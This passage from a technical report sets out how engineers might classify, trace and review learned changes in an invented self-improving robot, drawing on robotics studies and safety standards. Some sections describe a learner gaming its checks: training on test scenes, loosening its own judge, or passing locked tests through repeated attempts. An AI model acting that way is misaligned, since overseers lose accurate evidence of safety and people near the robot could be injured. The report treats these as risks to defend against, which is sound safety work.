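Suppose the arm in task B can move at 1.5 m/s. At that speed, the contact formula gives a force of about 720 N on the chest, more than two and a half times the 280 N limit. A serious injury is credible, the person is always within reach, and they have almost no time to move away. Without a fixed limit, the task belongs in class 4.

A monitored limit of 0.5 m/s reduces the force to 240 N. The blow would probably still hurt, but the worst credible injury is slight, so the task can move to class 2. If training produces a policy that tries to hand over the cup at 0.8 m/s, the safety function stops the arm. That function needs a performance level that matches the risk the task would pose without the limit.

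The speed limit is not enough by itself. If the person's back is against the chair, their chest cannot move away, and the first peak in force rises to about 274 N. That is barely within the limit, and the force must then fall to 140 N within half a second. Task B therefore also needs a force limit that makes the arm back off. The robot must keep its base still, both arms must have limits, and the controller must monitor the cup's speed too. A keep-out zone must protect the face, with enough margin for someone leaning forward. A dispenser that cannot heat the drink removes the risk of a scald.

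The same speed limit does little to reduce the danger from the blade in task D. *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of sharp tools mounted on a robot. At 0.25 m/s, a kitchen knife went 35 mm into a block of silicone when the robot did not react to the contact. Silicone differs from skin, but the result makes it hard to argue that a limit of 0.5 m/s rules out a serious cut.

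Haddadin and colleagues are more optimistic about stopping the robot when it detects contact. A blade takes longer to sink in than a hard, blunt blow takes to reach its peak force, so a fast reaction can make a stab shallower. But with the reaction and stopping times from the distance example, a blade moving freely at 0.5 m/s would travel almost 8 cm before it stopped. Flesh would shorten that distance, though probably not enough to prevent a deep cut.

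The worker's exposure also stays the same, because they stand beside the blade throughout. If their hand is 5 cm away, the blade reaches it in a tenth of a second. Task D therefore remains in class 4. At 2 cm/s, an attentive worker would have two and a half seconds to pull away. That might justify class 3, but the possible injury would still be serious. A lock that releases the blade only while the worker is behind a closed gate could lower the class further, as the locked door does for task A.

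## Tracing which tasks and safeguards a learned change affects

The invented robot has five tasks, but it may have only one set of learned weights. If it does, retraining it on new towel demonstrations also adjusts the weights it uses to lift the crate, and nobody can tell from the new weights how the lift will change. Tasks can also share a memory of past recoveries, a routine that resets the scene, or the settings that convert the policy's outputs into movements. Changing any of these for one task can affect the others that use it.

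A learned change takes the class of the most dangerous task it can reach. Engineers assume that it reaches every task that uses the changed component, unless they can show that a task is separate. Treating a harmless update to towel handling as an update to blade handling wastes some review time, while the opposite mistake could sever someone's finger. Luo and colleagues similarly recommend that the scope of a change determine which safety assumptions engineers check again.

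### What each kind of change puts at risk

Luo and colleagues list five kinds of change and the safety assumption each can invalidate. Many of the checks they suggest are design proposals, and nobody has yet tested them over several generations of a robot that revises its own learning.

| What changes | Assumption at risk | Suggested check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy or state estimator | The controller stays within its known bounds, delays and uncertainty | Recheck limits and timing; run monitored trials | Hidden contact; outdated estimates of uncertainty |
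| World model or training data | Imagined contacts and failure rates match real ones | Test on cases kept out of training; use the model only where tests support it | Rare damage |
| Reward, judge or selector | A high score means safe practice of the intended task | Tests the learner cannot alter; audits where scores disagree | Harms missing from the scoring rules; sensing errors that several scores share |
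| Memory, skills, runtime software or reset routine | A skill starts in a state it can handle and ends in one the robot can recover from | Check start and end conditions; test recovery separately; record versions | Damage that rollback cannot repair |
| Training or research code | The code keeps to its permissions and budget and cannot touch the tests | Restrict what it can write; lock the tests; keep an external stop | Harm from experiments that the rules permit |

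A state estimator uses sensor readings to work out where things are. Suppose a retrained estimator is more accurate but takes 0.2 seconds to process each image instead of 0.05. An arm carrying a crate at 0.5 m/s would then move 10 cm before it responds to an image, up from 2.5 cm, and might set the crate down with one edge over the side of a cart.

A world model predicts what will happen after an action, and a robot can practise inside it. If engineers refit the model mostly on towels, it may wrongly predict that a loose grip will hold anything. A policy trained there could learn to lift crates loosely and then drop real ones. Han and colleagues point out that a world model can also be used to plan the robot's actions directly, in which case the error affects the very next lift rather than only policies trained later. Engineers therefore have to establish how the robot uses the model before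 deciding which tasks a change affects.

A faulty success check can spread errors just as widely. Suppose a new check for towel folding tests only whether the gripper is empty and the object is at rest. If the robot uses the same check for task B, a cup lying on the floor will pass. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated system, SEAR, in which one run saved a faulty success check. Of the 699 later attempts that this check passed, 91 percent were failures. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 percent for two similar runs without the check.

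Changes to a robot's memory are easy to overlook because they need not alter the model's weights, as *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes. An engineer who compares the old and new weights may find no difference, even if the robot has saved a useful trick from towel folding, such as pulling harder when the cloth snags. If the robot recalls that trick when a crate snags on a shelf, it could pull the shelf over.

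Training code has the widest reach, since it can affect every task the robot learns afterward. A coding agent might add the test scenes to the training data, so that the policy improves on the tests but nowhere else. An agent can also cause harm without breaking any rules. If it schedules 2,000 practice lifts overnight, the gripper pads may be so worn by morning that crates slip.

### How far learning spreads between tasks

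Training a robot on new tasks can severely reduce its performance on tasks it learned earlier. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a real two-armed robot on ten tasks, including hanging up a cup and folding a towel. Each task was scored from 0 to 100 by the steps the robot completed. When the robot learned five single-arm tasks in sequence, with each round of training using only the newest task's data, its average score at the end was 31, compared with 87 when a separate copy of the policy learned each task. It scored zero on hanging up the cup, which it had learned before folding the towel. For five two-arm tasks, the average was 38, compared with 88 for separate copies.

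Replay, which mixes stored demonstrations of earlier tasks into the new training, raised both averages to 97. But the usual amount of replay was not enough when single-arm and two-arm tasks alternated. Training on one arm taught the policy to suppress the other, and performance on the two-arm tasks fell sharply. Zhu, Hong and colleagues reduced the average loss to 2.7 points by replaying more old data and favouring the two-arm tasks. On the invented robot, towel demonstrations that use only one arm might similarly make the other arm lift less, so that one side of the crate drops.

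Simulated experiments show the same large effect of replay. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two large pretrained policies on sequences of ten tasks. Without replay, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 56 to 76 percentage points. With replay, the change ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 7. A little retraining restored skills that seemed lost, but a robot that attempts a forgotten lift before it is retrained could injure someone standing under the crate.

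Some training methods seem to need no replay. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), Hu, Shim and colleagues combined a pretrained policy, a small set of trainable weights and reinforcement learning from the policy's own current attempts. Across three sets of simulated tasks, average performance on earlier tasks fell by at most one percentage point, and on one set it improved. Removing any of the three ingredients significantly increased forgetting. This is good evidence that a shared network can learn a new task without badly degrading its performance on old ones, at least in simulation.

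A robot that passes a retest on lifting a crate may still fail the same lift in different light, so a successful retest doesn't prove that a learned change left the task unaffected. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with replay and found almost no forgetting in the standard simulated tests. They then repeated the tests under altered conditions, such as different lighting, object arrangements or starting positions for the arm. Success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 16 to 48 points, depending on the set of tasks, and often dropped almost to zero after the policy had learned one or two more tasks.

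These results are also limited as safety evidence because all four studies measure only whether the robot completes its tasks, not how fast it moves or how hard it might hit someone. Even if the robot retains a skill perfectly, the task may be less safe than before.

### Narrowing the reach

Engineers can try to confine a change by freezing most of the network and training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Whether this works depends on what happens to the adapter afterwards. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a real robot arm that learned five tasks in sequence. The table shows the average drop in success on earlier tasks.

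| Training method | Average loss on earlier tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Retrain the whole network | 80.0 |
| Train an adapter, then merge it into the shared weights | 76.9 |
| Retrain with replay | 17.1 |
| Keep a frozen network and separate adapters (CLARE) | −2.9, a slight gain |

Merging a small adapter into the shared weights did almost as much damage as retraining everything. Keeping the adapters separate prevented this, so separation matters more than adapter size. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, giving each task its own weights reduced forgetting to zero.

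Separate adapters do not guarantee unchanged behaviour, because the system still has to choose which one to use. CLARE's router compares what the robot currently senses with the data used to train each adapter and picks the closest match. Römer and colleagues realised that an adapter added for a new task could be chosen during an old one, with unpredictable results, and they added extra matching networks to prevent this. On the invented robot, a towel draped over a crate might make a router select the towel adapter. It would be safer to choose the adapter by something outside the learning system, such as the workstation where the robot is parked.

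In the hardware tests with CLARE, the arm put a bowl on a plate in all ten attempts after learning that task, in eight after learning the next one, and in nine at the end. The drop may be chance, since ten attempts are too few to distinguish a small loss from none.

Engineers also have to check whether the boundaries between modules match the boundaries between tasks. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the second-placed entry in a robotics competition, which has separate adapters for picking, placing, opening and closing, each trained on examples from many tasks. If the invented robot used this design, improving how it picks up towels would also change how it picks up the cup, the crate and the workpiece for the milling machine. In *RoboBRIDGE* (2026), basic skills have their own adapters, and the robot handles a skill without one by averaging all the others. A change to the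 towel adapter would therefore also affect every skill that relies on that average.

The settings that scale a policy's outputs into movements can also connect modules. In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) replayed recorded movements in simulation, replacing only the scaling settings with those from a related dataset. Successful runs fell from 28 of 28 to 2, although no weight had changed. Tai therefore treats these settings as part of the policy.

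*FAN* adds evidence from a real two-armed robot whose tasks included towel folding. When the researchers recalculated the scaling for each new task, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 23 points out of 100, even with replay. When they fixed the scaling in advance, those scores stayed almost the same.

Engineers can test a claim of separation fairly easily by feeding the old and new software the same recorded camera images from the crate task, with the same random seed, and comparing the commands. If the commands differ, the towel update has affected the crate task. Identical commands are weaker evidence of separation, because a router might still behave differently in situations the recordings don't contain.

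### A faster towel fold

Suppose staff teach the robot a quicker way to fold towels, and the update raises the arm's speed from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s. The table shows which tasks the update can affect and which evidence would be stale, meaning it no longer applies to the changed robot.

| Task and class | Shared weights | Separate modules | Evidence that becomes stale if the update reaches the task |
|---|---|---|---|
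| A: towels, class 1 | Reached | Reached | How far the arms travel after the door opens, if measured at 0.5 m/s |
| B: cup, class 2 | Reached | Not reached | Spill tests; the record of how rarely the speed limit stops the arm |
| C: crate, class 3 | Reached | Not reached | Grip tests; contact measurements; stopping distance; barrier position |
| D: blade, class 4 | Reached | Not reached | Cutting trials; stopping distance of the blade |
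| E: milling machine, class 1 with major equipment damage | Reached | Not reached | Loading trials; estimates of collision damage |

With shared weights, the update belongs in class 4 because nobody has yet ruled out that the arm will also move faster with the blade. The update belongs in class 1 if the modules are separate.

The result for separate modules depends on each module having its own fixed scaling. Suppose instead that all five tasks use the same settings and that an output z between 0 and 1 stands for a speed of

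v = ℓ + zw

where ℓ is the lowest speed in the training data and w is the width of the range. (In practice, engineers usually leave out the most extreme one percent at each end.) If new settings ℓ′ and w′ replace the old ones, the same output produces a speed that differs by

Δv = (ℓ′ − ℓ) + z(w′ − w)

Before the update, speeds range from −0.5 to 0.5 m/s, so ℓ is −0.5 and w is 1. The faster towel data widen the range to ±0.8 m/s, so ℓ′ is −0.8 and w′ is 1.6. For an output z, the speed therefore changes by −0.3 + 0.6z m/s. An output of 0.5 still keeps the arm at rest, but an output of 1 now moves it 0.3 m/s faster in every task. The update would therefore affect how the robot moves the blade, even though the modules are separate. Tai proposes calculating such differences before the robot moves, which requires only the two sets of settings and some sample outputs.

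A learned change makes different evidence stale in different tasks. With the same braking force, an arm moving at 0.8 m/s travels 2.56 times as far before it stops as one moving at 0.5 m/s, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. In task A, this matters when someone opens the door, which cuts power to the arms. Engineers have to repeat the power-cut test if they ran it only at 0.5 m/s, but not if they ran it at the arm's top speed of 1.5 m/s. Testing at the highest speed the hardware or a fixed limit allows saves work later, because learning cannot make the robot exceed that speed.

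Task B stays in class 2 because of its monitored speed limit of 0.5 m/s, but the limit may now stop the arm during handovers and spill the drink. The old policy kept the arm below 0.5 m/s on its own, which would have protected the person if the monitor had failed unnoticed. With the new policy, the arm could hit the person harder than the contact limit allows if the monitor failed in the same way.

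In this example, the speed limit cannot apply in the towel room, because the arm reaches 0.8 m/s there. Something must therefore switch the limit on for task B, and that switch has to be outside the learning system. If the robot's own guess about its current task controls the switch, a wrong guess could remove the limit while the arm is beside a seated person.

In task C, a crate that slips from a height of one metre lands 23 cm to the side if the arm was moving at 0.5 m/s, and 36 cm if it was moving at 0.8 m/s. At the higher speed, a barrier with 30 cm of clearance would no longer keep the crate away from people's feet. In task D, the blade would travel at least 12 cm before stopping, up from almost 8 cm. In task E, the arm could hit the spindle with 2.56 times as much energy.

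Much of the old evidence still holds after a learned change, such as the crate's weight, the blade's sharpness and how often people walk past. To avoid repeating every check, Luo and colleagues recommend recording which version of each component a check covered. When a version changes, engineers mark only the checks that depended on it as stale. They could not identify those checks from a single date on the robot's whole safety file. A stale check may still be right, but engineers cannot use it to support a lower injury class or the release of the update until someone repeats it or shows that the change doesn't matter.

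Tasks controlled by separate modules still use the same arms. Faster towel folding may wear the joints and gripper pads that later hold the crate, even if the crate policy is unchanged. The towel update can stay in class 1, but engineers should check whether the old inspection schedule is still frequent enough.

### When every change lands in the top class

One objection to this rule is that many of the most capable learning robots use one large network for everything. Every update to such a robot would get the same class as the blade task, even if it only taught the robot to fold more neatly, so the site would be back to reviewing all changes equally.

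The objection is correct for a robot with a shared network and no other protection. Classifying its tasks would not help anyone choose between updates. It would still show which task makes every update take so much work to review, and engineers can often do something about that task.

The most promising response is to make the dangerous tasks safer with safeguards outside the network, such as locks and barriers. Engineers can inspect these, but they cannot yet inspect a network and see which tasks an update has changed. If the robot has no way to release the tool lock on its blade, no update can enable task D, and the highest remaining class is 3. If a barrier also prevents the crate from landing on anyone, and fixed limits keep any blow from the arm or crate slight, the highest class may fall to 2. All five tasks can then share a network without every towel update requiring a major review.

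Separate modules are another option, but they may slow the robot's learning. When Hu and colleagues gave each task its own weights, learning one task did not help with the others. A company that advertises a robot's ability to learn from everything it does probably wouldn't accept that for every task. The company could separate only the dangerous tasks, for example by giving the crate lift its own frozen policy while towels, cups and the milling machine share a network. Most learning would still be shared, and a towel update would need class 2 scrutiny at most, provided that the scaling, memory and reset routines were also separate.

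Evidence that modern training methods cause little forgetting is a poor reason to lower an update's class. A developer might argue that, with these methods, an update to one task can be presumed harmless to the rest. The results with replay and reinforcement learning give some support to this argument and are a good reason to prefer those methods. But most of the evidence comes from simulation, and Ruiz and colleagues found large losses that the standard tests missed. Success rates also would not show that an arm now moves faster.

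If none of these options is practical, the site can collect several updates to the shared network and review them together. A thorough weekly review may be feasible even if reviewing every new fold separately is not. Batching would delay improvements, and if the combined update failed, engineers would have to find which change was responsible.

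## Matching the review to the class and the change

Once engineers know the most dangerous task a learned change can affect, they have to decide who checks the change and how thoroughly. Other fields already tie scrutiny to danger. The US military does this for software in weapons, and standards bodies do it for AI near safety functions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to medical software in advance. A review table for a robot that learns a new towel fold overnight can borrow from all of these rules, though none were written for such a robot.

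### Severity and control

The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, grades a possible accident by the worst injury, financial loss or environmental damage it could cause. Environmental damage matters little for the five tasks.

| Severity | Injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
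| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

For software, engineers combine severity with a second grade, the degree of control the software has over the hazard. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a conference presentation on the standard of the same name, describes five degrees of control. Together, the two grades give an index from 1 to 5, and software rated 1 needs the most work.

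| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing else can reliably step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: someone or something else must complete the command, and there are several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software only informs an operator | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
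| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning how deeply engineers analyse and test the software. At index 1, they analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at 3 the design analysis as well. At 4 they run only safety tests, and at 5 they do no safety-specific work.

In task D, the blade could sever a finger, which is a permanent partial disability, so the severity is critical. The worker's hand is too close for anything to intervene in time, so the policy's control is autonomous and the index is 1. In task C, a falling crate also leaves no time to intervene, but a broken foot that heals is only marginal in severity, so the index is 3.

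The standard's rule for unfinished work is worth copying. If engineers have not completed the required analysis and tests, they assign the hazard a risk level based on the index, and an index of 1 means high risk. A project therefore cannot make a hazard look less risky by skipping the review.

Other parts suit a learning robot less well. A $90,000 repair to the milling machine in task E would count as negligible, the same category as a bruise, because the financial bands are meant for military programmes. Code analysis is also of little use on a neural network, so reviewers have to rely more on tests and on safeguards outside the network.

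The current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which lightly revises the 2012 text. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a US defence department presentation, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition. The Department of the Air Force's safety supplement of 1 May, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still refers to edition E.

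### What the AI is used for

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It uses two criteria in place of severity of harm: how well engineers can verify this kind of AI, and how close it is to a safety function.

The report has three technology classes, which are unrelated to ISO's robot classes. Engineers can develop and check class I AI with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give the AI the properties it needs. No adequate set of methods is known for class III. A large neural network that controls a robot arm is hard to place in class I.

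The report then separates uses of AI by their relation to the safety function:

| Use | Relation to the safety function | Example for the invented robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A learned detector that stops the arm when a hand approaches |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A learned model that warns staff about a failing sensor |
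| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions | A coding agent that helps write the stop function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A cup policy that runs into the speed limit more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A towel policy, if the power cut works even at the arm's top speed |

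For use D, the report sets no specific functional safety requirements for the AI. For the other uses, the requirements depend on the technology class, and no accepted method achieves sufficient risk reduction for class III AI.

Use C is the most instructive for a learning robot. The faster cup policy does not change the speed monitor but depends on it more than the previous policy did. A reviewer who asked only whether the update changed a safety function would miss this added dependence.

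The technical report can only provide information, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification with parts that cover requirements, guidance and worked examples. Both documents concern the design of a system that contains AI, so a site would still need its own rule for each later change.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

A company that sells AI-enabled medical software can submit a plan for future modifications, called a predetermined change control plan, to the FDA together with the product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those modifications without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022. The agency published its final guidance on AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

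A plan has three parts. The first describes the modifications. The second is a protocol for each modification's data, retraining, testing and release, including the results the modification must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, including how these changes might interact. A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules, which require a new application if the change is significant.

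The FDA does not regulate warehouse robots, but a site could use the same idea for task B. An independent reviewer might approve a plan that lets the robot learn new grips and routes for handing over a cup. The arm would have to stay below 0.5 m/s without help from the speed monitor, the cup would have to remain upright, and the path would have to stay below the person's face. Changes within these limits would need only automatic tests. A policy that commanded 0.8 m/s would exceed the speed limit and go to an engineer.

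Writing such a plan takes longer than approving one change, so it is worthwhile only for tasks that change often. The plan works best when engineers can measure every boundary, such as "no faster than 0.5 m/s". A boundary like "no more alarming to the person" is harder to test.

### Rules for accepting a robot's own changes

Researchers have begun to propose rules specifically for robots that improve themselves. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes one for changes to a robot's harness, the software that chooses which skill to use, follows its progress and checks whether it worked. After each mission, the system may propose changes, such as a different way to recover from a blocked path. Each proposal must name the component it affects, the records that prompted it, the intended effect and the version to restore if the change fails.

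The robot may adopt a proposal only if it meets four conditions:

- The requirements for safety and evidence remain intact.
- Results do not get worse on a fixed set of checks.
- Results improve on a measure chosen beforehand.
- The change has authorisation for release.

The component that proposes changes is not allowed to weaken these conditions, the check that decides whether a task step succeeded, or the safety interlocks beneath the harness. Without this rule, the easiest way to pass the second condition might be to remove a difficult check. A mission already under way keeps its old configuration, so the robot's behaviour cannot change halfway through a job.

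Wang and colleagues demonstrated the harness on a real four-legged robot. In response to a spoken request, it walked 17.6 metres to a storage area, photographed it, sent a report and walked back. But Wang and colleagues report only a plan for testing the four conditions, with no results. The conditions also exclude changes to a model's weights, the changes most likely to alter how an arm moves. For the invented robot, the conditions are a sensible design principle, but no physical evidence supports them yet.

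Evidence from software is stronger. In *Self-Harness* (2026), software agents proposed changes to their own harnesses, and the system kept only those that did not lower benchmark results. Pass rates improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. *Self-Harness* warns that changes with higher stakes would need stronger conditions than an unchanged pass rate. A robot could maintain its pass rate at lifting crates while swinging each one closer to people.

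*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey by Nguyen and colleagues, arranges the checks in five layers, starting with the least resource-intensive. A trust region limits how much one update can change the robot. A simulator or world model then tests the update. A "monotonicity" check rejects it if a protected safety skill has got worse, and an alignment check compares the robot's goals with those of the people it works for. In the outermost layer, people can pause learning, restore an earlier version and protect certain components from change.

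Some of the layers have experimental support. For example, a Unitree G1 humanoid crossed a beam 20 cm wide twenty times without falling when its learned controller worked with a simpler, interpretable footstep planner. The experiment supports keeping part of the controller out of the learning process, but it did not test the full sequence of checks. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that enforces the monotonicity layer.

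That missing layer matters for task B. Suppose the robot has learned to hold on to the cup if the person pulls their hand back. People rarely do this, so an update could erase the skill while improving the average handover. The test set has to include the rare case on purpose. Ordinary measures of forgetting are not enough. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites simulated experiments in which reducing forgetting did not reliably preserve safety.

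### Acceptance and release

Zhou and colleagues grade self-improving robots from L0 to L5. At L0, the robot makes no lasting improvement without people's help. At L1, it improves what it does on one task, and at L2, it also improves how it learns that task. L3 and L4 correspond to L1 and L2, but the gains carry over to other tasks. L5 requires independent evidence that each revision of the learning procedure makes later improvement more effective, and none of the systems they survey has shown this.

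These levels are useful for review because they separate changes to what a robot does from changes to how it learns. A bad grip affects the tasks that use it, but a bad training procedure can keep producing bad grips. Like the L0 to L3 scale of Han and colleagues, the levels do not measure danger.

Zhou and colleagues also distinguish acceptance of a change from release. Acceptance makes the change part of the version from which the robot continues learning. Release authorises the robot to operate physically under stated conditions, including in restricted trials that collect evidence. For task C, an engineer might release a new lifting policy only for trials with an empty crate in a closed aisle. If the policy does well, the site can accept it as a basis for more training without releasing it for work near passers-by.

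This separation partly solves the problem of late reviews, because the robot needs permission before its first practice lift as well as before its first working one. It also lets a site reject a change for use without discarding what the robot has learned.

### A review table

The following table was made for this report and does not come from any standard. Its rows are the four task classes, and a change belongs in the row of the most dangerous task it could affect. Its columns separate changes to what the robot does, how it learns and what keeps it safe. There is no column for the number of tasks a change affects, because the row already takes those tasks into account.

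| Highest task class reached | What the robot does: weights, skills, memory, scaling | How it learns: reward, training judge, reset routine, training code | What keeps it safe: fixed limits, release tests, safety records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic tests | Engineer approval | Refusal |
| 2 | Engineer approval | Independent review | Refusal |
| 3 | Independent review | Independent review | Refusal |
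| 4 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

With automatic tests alone, a change that passes goes into use without human review. The tests run on a system that the learner cannot alter. Engineer approval also requires someone who knows the task to read the record of the change, watch the worst test runs and sign off. An independent reviewer, who did not make the change and gains nothing from its release, can demand new physical trials or block the change. Whether the law also requires an outside body is a separate question.

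Refusal applies to changes the learning system makes. People can still alter a speed limit or a release test, but they have to treat the change as a redesign and reassess the affected tasks. Changes to Class 4 tasks are refused because the robot is not allowed to do those tasks alone, however good its policy is.

The table leaves out two cases. If a change can affect a task that could cause major equipment damage, such as loading the milling machine, it needs at least an engineer's approval, even in class 1. If an independent reviewer has approved a plan for a class 2 task, as in the cup example, changes within the plan need only automatic tests.

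Matching the review to the class can save a lot of time. Suppose the robot learns 48 new behaviours in a shift, with 40 in class 1, six in class 2 and two in class 3. If each class 2 change needs a 20-minute approval and each class 3 change needs a day of independent review, the approvals take two hours and the reviews take two days. Giving every change a day of trials would take 48 days. But two days of review per shift is still too much for one reviewer, so the site would have to limit or combine its class 3 changes.

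### The towel update under review

The faster towel fold raises the arm's speed from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s. This changes what the robot does, so it belongs in the first column. Its row depends on how engineers built the robot.

| Design of the robot | Most dangerous task reached | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules, each with its own scaling | A (towels), class 1 | Automatic tests |
| Separate modules with shared scaling | D (blade), class 4 | Refusal |
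| Shared weights | D (blade), class 4 | Refusal |
| Shared weights, with the blade locked away | C (crate), class 3 | Independent review |
| Shared weights, with the blade locked away, a barrier around the crate and limits that keep any blow slight | B (cup), class 2 | Engineer approval |

Even in the first design, the update has to wait if engineers have tested the door's power cut only at 0.5 m/s. Until someone repeats that test at the higher speed, the automatic tests would rely on a class that is no longer supported by evidence.

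In the fourth design, an independent reviewer would want to know whether the crate now also moves faster and so could land beyond its barrier if dropped. The reviewer could ask the site to move the barrier or the developers to fix the scaling, and either might be quicker than arguing about whether the faster lift is safe.

A refusal lasts only until someone locks the blade away or shows that the blade task is separate. Until then, the robot can keep the new fold in simulation or practise it in a cell with no blade.

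### Tasks classed too low

A review table makes it more tempting to underestimate how often people are within the robot's reach, because most changes that affect only class 1 tasks go into use without human review.

A team can also make a dangerous change look harmless by keeping the classes the same but changing what they apply to. For example, it might move a risky step out of the crate task and call it part of a reset routine, or describe a shared component as a separate module.

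The military standard limits this freedom by requiring formal approval for any change to its severity and probability definitions. It also does not allow engineers to record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training, warnings or protective equipment. A robot site can copy both rules. It can also ask a second assessor to classify each task without seeing the first result, and choose someone whose pay and deadlines do not depend on the release.

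If a second assessment takes half a day, assessing all five tasks takes two and a half days, plus more whenever a task changes. That is practical for a warehouse, but the maker of a household robot with hundreds of tasks would have to check a random sample and accept that some mistakes get through. Independent assessors may also rate tasks as more dangerous than they are, because people will blame them for an injury but not for a slow robot.

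### Small changes that add up

Suppose each update to the crate policy lowers grip force by 2 percent, which reduces wear on the gripper. The release tests compare each version with the one before it and allow a difference of 5 percent. Every update passes, but after 20 updates the robot has lost a third of its grip force. A trust region that limits only the size of each step would not prevent this.

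Engineers should therefore also compare each version with the last one that people reviewed in full. With the same 5 percent allowance, the third update would fail and trigger a new review. The drawback is that harmless improvements also add up, so a robot that learns quickly will need repeated full reviews.

The chance of an accident accumulates in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues give a simple upper bound for it. If δₖ is an upper limit on the probability of a physical safety violation in round k, then over K rounds

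P(at least one violation) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

The updates need not be independent, but the risk limit for each one has to remain valid as the robot and its learning procedure change. With 250 updates a year and a limit of 0.1 percent for each, the risk for the year is at most 25 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the site would have to show that each update carries a risk of no more than 1 in 25,000.

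Physical trials could hardly show that for a policy that changes every working day. This is a strong reason to rely mostly on fixed limits, because a lock on the blade does not need new evidence each time the robot learns to fold. The sum also has to include practice, because a robot that drops a crate on someone during a trial has hurt them even if the site later rejects the update.

### Approvals given without reading

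An engineer who has approved 200 harmless changes is likely to expect the next one to be harmless. If 60 changes arrive in an eight-hour day, the engineer has at most eight minutes for each. Their approval then adds little to the automatic tests, but everyone else may be less careful because they think a person has checked.

The engineer can judge a change faster if its record includes the information that Wang and colleagues require, the classes the change affects, and video of the worst runs. It also helps if the engineer writes down one thing that could go wrong before seeing the test score, since a high score makes it tempting to stop looking.

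To check whether engineers are reading the changes they approve, the site can plant faulty ones in the queue. One might claim to affect only towels while altering the scaling for every task. Planted changes must be marked so that the release system blocks them even if an engineer approves them. An engineer who misses several probably has too many changes to review, and the site should lower the daily limit before blaming the engineer.

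Planting one fake change for every 20 real ones adds about 5 percent to the work, and some staff will resent being tested. A daily limit is more of a burden. At 20 minutes each, ten approvals take more than three hours, and any further changes have to wait until the next day or go into a batch. Software could do part of the reading, but it also misses things. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes ShieldAgent, a program that checked the actions of other software agents against written rules with a recall of 90.1 percent. At that rate, a similar check on robot updates would miss about one violation in ten.

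### A learner that revises its own judge

A robot needs some way to check whether its attempts succeeded, and that check is sometimes wrong. Wang and colleagues sent their robot around a circuit that began and ended at the same place. When the robot received the route, it was already 23 cm from the goal, within the permitted 40 cm. A check of distance alone would have passed a robot that never moved. Their check also required the robot to leave and come back.

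Some improvements to such a judge should be allowed, but if the learner can revise the judge, it can raise its score by making the judge more lenient. Errors may also be harder to notice if one learned model both proposes an action and assesses its safety, because it can make the same mistake in both steps.

The review table therefore separates two judges. The training judge helps the robot learn and may be changed with a person's approval. The release tests determine what the robot may do near people, and the learner may not change them. Zhou and colleagues make a similar division, in which the learner also cannot read the external evaluator's tasks or train on them. When a training judge changes, the external evaluator compares robots trained with the old judge to robots trained with the new one. Counting how many updates each judge accepts would be misleading, because a lax judge accepts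 more.

Even if the release tests are locked so that the learner cannot change them, an unsafe policy can pass if the learner makes enough attempts. Suppose an unsafe policy has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the learner submits 20 unsafe variants and their results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. Detailed feedback makes this worse because the learner can adapt to the particular crates and positions in the tests.

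The site can limit how many variants the learner submits, return only a pass or a fail, and reserve some test scenes that the learner has never faced for a final check. Once results from those scenes have influenced training, staff have to build new ones. This may mean buying different towels for a towel task, while a crate task requires more loads, more robot time and more trials in a closed aisle. Withholding details also slows real improvement, because a developer who learns only that a lift failed has to work out why.

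## Checking whether a change needs outside approval

A site can decide how closely to review a learned change, but the law may also require an assessment by an outside body. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will determine when the European Union requires one, replacing the 2006 Machinery Directive. Robots placed on the market under the Directive before that date may stay on sale.

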